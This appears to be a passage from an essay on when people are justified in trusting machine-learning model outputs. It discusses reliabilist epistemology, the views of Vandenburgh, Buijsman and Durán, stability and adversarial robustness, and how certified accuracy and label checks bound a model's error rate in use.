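The study is an incomplete counterexample to the supplier's argument because its noise test used random changes, which do not establish stability under the worst permitted change. Žliobaitė's practical advice doesn't depend on this. She recommends that developers train several admissible models, measure how much they disagree, and accept a modest loss of accuracy for better agreement. She does not object to using disagreeing models for prediction, ranking or decision support, as long as nobody treats their outputs as measurements.

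### Knowledge and nearby cases

Philosophers have asked when a person may believe a model's output. Many start from reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's 1979 view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which concerns all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, which concerns situations linked to the one at hand. A high score on test data is evidence of global reliability at best.

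Vandenburgh argues that the supplier's three premises, which are high accuracy, stability and freedom from measurement bias, aren't enough to justify trusting a model. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that always returns "healthy" is right 98% of the time. It is also perfectly stable, and every measurement behind it can be free of bias, but its output provides no information about any particular patient.

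According to Vandenburgh, people should trust a model only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Someone who looks at a stopped clock showing 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14 has a true belief but doesn't know the time. A belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. For a model, this means that the output must be correct in all nearby situations in which the model would return it.

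One of Vandenburgh's examples is a COVID-19 detector that relies partly on how much space an X-ray shows above the patient's shoulders. Even when it correctly detects COVID-19, it might have given the same output for a healthy patient in the same position. Vandenburgh therefore wants models to use the right features, but he judges this by their outputs, not their internal calculations. For example, a model might determine whether x is 0 or 1 by computing x + 0.3xy, where y is also 0 or 1, and outputting 1 if the result exceeds 0.5. The calculation includes the irrelevant y, but the output is always correct, so the model meets his requirement.

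Vandenburgh's condition requires a model to be correct under changes that could easily happen where it is used, rather than over the usual perturbation sets. If a patient stands a few centimetres further to the left, many pixels change, but the situation is nearly the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, no pixel differs from the sick patient's image, but the situation is remote from normal hospital practice. Vandenburgh therefore requires resistance to adversarial examples only where attacks are likely, as on social media. Similarly, people can know a zebra when they see one in normal circumstances, even though a mule painted to look like a zebra could fool them.

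The condition also considers only nearby situations in which the output stays the same. Suppose a detector correctly returns "COVID-19" for an X-ray but returns "healthy" after a slight change to the image. The detector is unstable, but this change does not undermine the belief that the patient has COVID-19. The belief is undermined if the detector would also have returned "COVID-19" for a similar patient without the disease. A stability test can miss this fault because it checks only whether the output stays the same.

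### Reliability near the input

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, sets a less demanding standard, for justified belief instead of knowledge. According to Grote and colleagues' summary of his view, the model only needs to be reliable for inputs similar to the actual one. This local range must be large enough to show that the output is not right by accident. For example, someone who adds two numbers instead of multiplying them gets 2 × 2 right, but a range that contains only this problem is too small to justify the method.

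Suppose a mole classifier is 99% accurate for the 90% of patients with light skin and 60% accurate for the 10% with dark skin. Its overall accuracy is about 95%. If skin tone partly determines which inputs count as similar, the relevant accuracy for a patient with dark skin is 60%, and a doctor would not be justified in believing the output.

Local reliability requires correct outputs for most similar inputs, so a few rare failures need not matter. The share of random changes that alter an output is more relevant than whether any change can alter it. A certificate with a radius of 4/255 per pixel rules out any change of output within that radius, which is more than Buijsman's view requires. But the radius is probably too small, because two ordinary photographs of the same mole can easily differ by more than that.

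### Computational reliabilism

Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, asks what entitles scientists to regard a model as reliable when they can't follow its internal workings. He calls his answer computational reliabilism. An output is justified if it comes from a reliable system, meaning one that tends to produce true or scientifically valid outputs over "an appropriate range of cases". Evidence of this tendency comes from three kinds of indicator:

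- technical performance, such as accuracy, error rates and tolerance of changed conditions;
- scientific practice, such as expert knowledge and accepted theories that developers have built into the system;
- social processes, such as debates in which other scientists check the outputs against what they know.

Durán considers good technical performance necessary but not sufficient. His main example is a network that classified about 1,850 ID photographs as showing criminals or non-criminals. Its makers reported a score of 0.954. Durán describes this as 95% accuracy, but the score measures ranking. The network rated a random person from the criminal group above a random person from the other group about 95% of the time. When the makers retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán replies that no accepted theory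 connects crime to the shape of a face, so the score cannot justify calling anyone a criminal.

The labels in the example recorded who was convicted or wanted, which is only a proxy for who committed a crime. The third premise is therefore false in this case, so the example does not refute the supplier's argument. Durán's example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, is closer to a counterexample. He describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to local doctors' best judgement. He concludes that a system may be reliable in only one place.

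Computational reliabilism does not require any particular degree of stability. A stability test is one technical indicator among many, and its importance depends on what the model is used for. Durán acknowledges that he has not settled how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. A hospital would therefore get little guidance from his account if its model had good robust accuracy but its doctors were sceptical of it.

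Grote and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the 2018 and 2021 versions of computational reliabilism. Those versions relied on expert trust and a history of successful use, and so assumed that people already agree on how to judge a model. But introducing a model can upset that agreement. In criminal justice, for example, people dispute how much weight judges should give to risk scores. Computational reliabilism may then presuppose the agreed way of judging models that it is supposed to provide.

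Durán (2026) partly answers this objection by treating disagreement as a normal part of the process. When the search system BenevolentAI identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, a critic warned that the drug might leave some patients vulnerable to other infections. Its supporters largely agreed with the warning for patients with weak immune systems, and research continued. But the scientists in this debate broadly agreed about what would count as evidence. If the judges and lawyers in a court don't agree on that, they still have no orderly way to settle whether a risk score is reliable.

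### Whether better metrics bring better models

Even if the supplier raises the model's scores further, the model may not improve, as developers hope, in ways that nobody can fully measure, such as its performance in real use. CSET's reason for caution is that even the measured properties hardly improved together in the Stanford group's experiments with image models.

This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. The gains from starting with a pre-trained model did spread, and the experiments didn't directly measure success in use, so they couldn't test whether better scores predict it. CSET also concludes, more hopefully, that because developers can often improve one property without harming the others, they could in principle work through a complete list of the properties that matter. However, it is difficult to know when such a list is complete.

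### What the two conditions contribute

Neither condition is necessary for relying on a model. A constant sensor offset does no harm if it was there from the start of training, and a model that nobody will attack can be useful even if it has adversarial examples. But when both conditions hold, a test score can provide an upper limit on the model's error rate in use.

Suppose a mole classifier has a certified accuracy of 90%, and a comparison with biopsies shows that at most 2% of the test labels are wrong. Leaving sampling error aside, the model is correct and provably stable for at least 88% of patients like those in the test. A new camera that changes each photograph by no more than the certified limit can't raise the error rate for such patients above 12%. Even a slight change of camera could do so if the model had no certificates, and without the biopsies, the 90% would measure only how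 often the model's outputs match the doctors' labels.

Now suppose that 5% of the patients at a new clinic have skin conditions that were absent from the test. In the worst case, the model is wrong about all of them, and the limit on its error rate rises to

0.95 × 12% + 5% = 16.4%.

The clinic has to find the 5% by comparing its own patients with those in the test, because stability tests and calibration can't provide it. It can lower the limit only by testing the model on the kinds of patient that were missing from the test.
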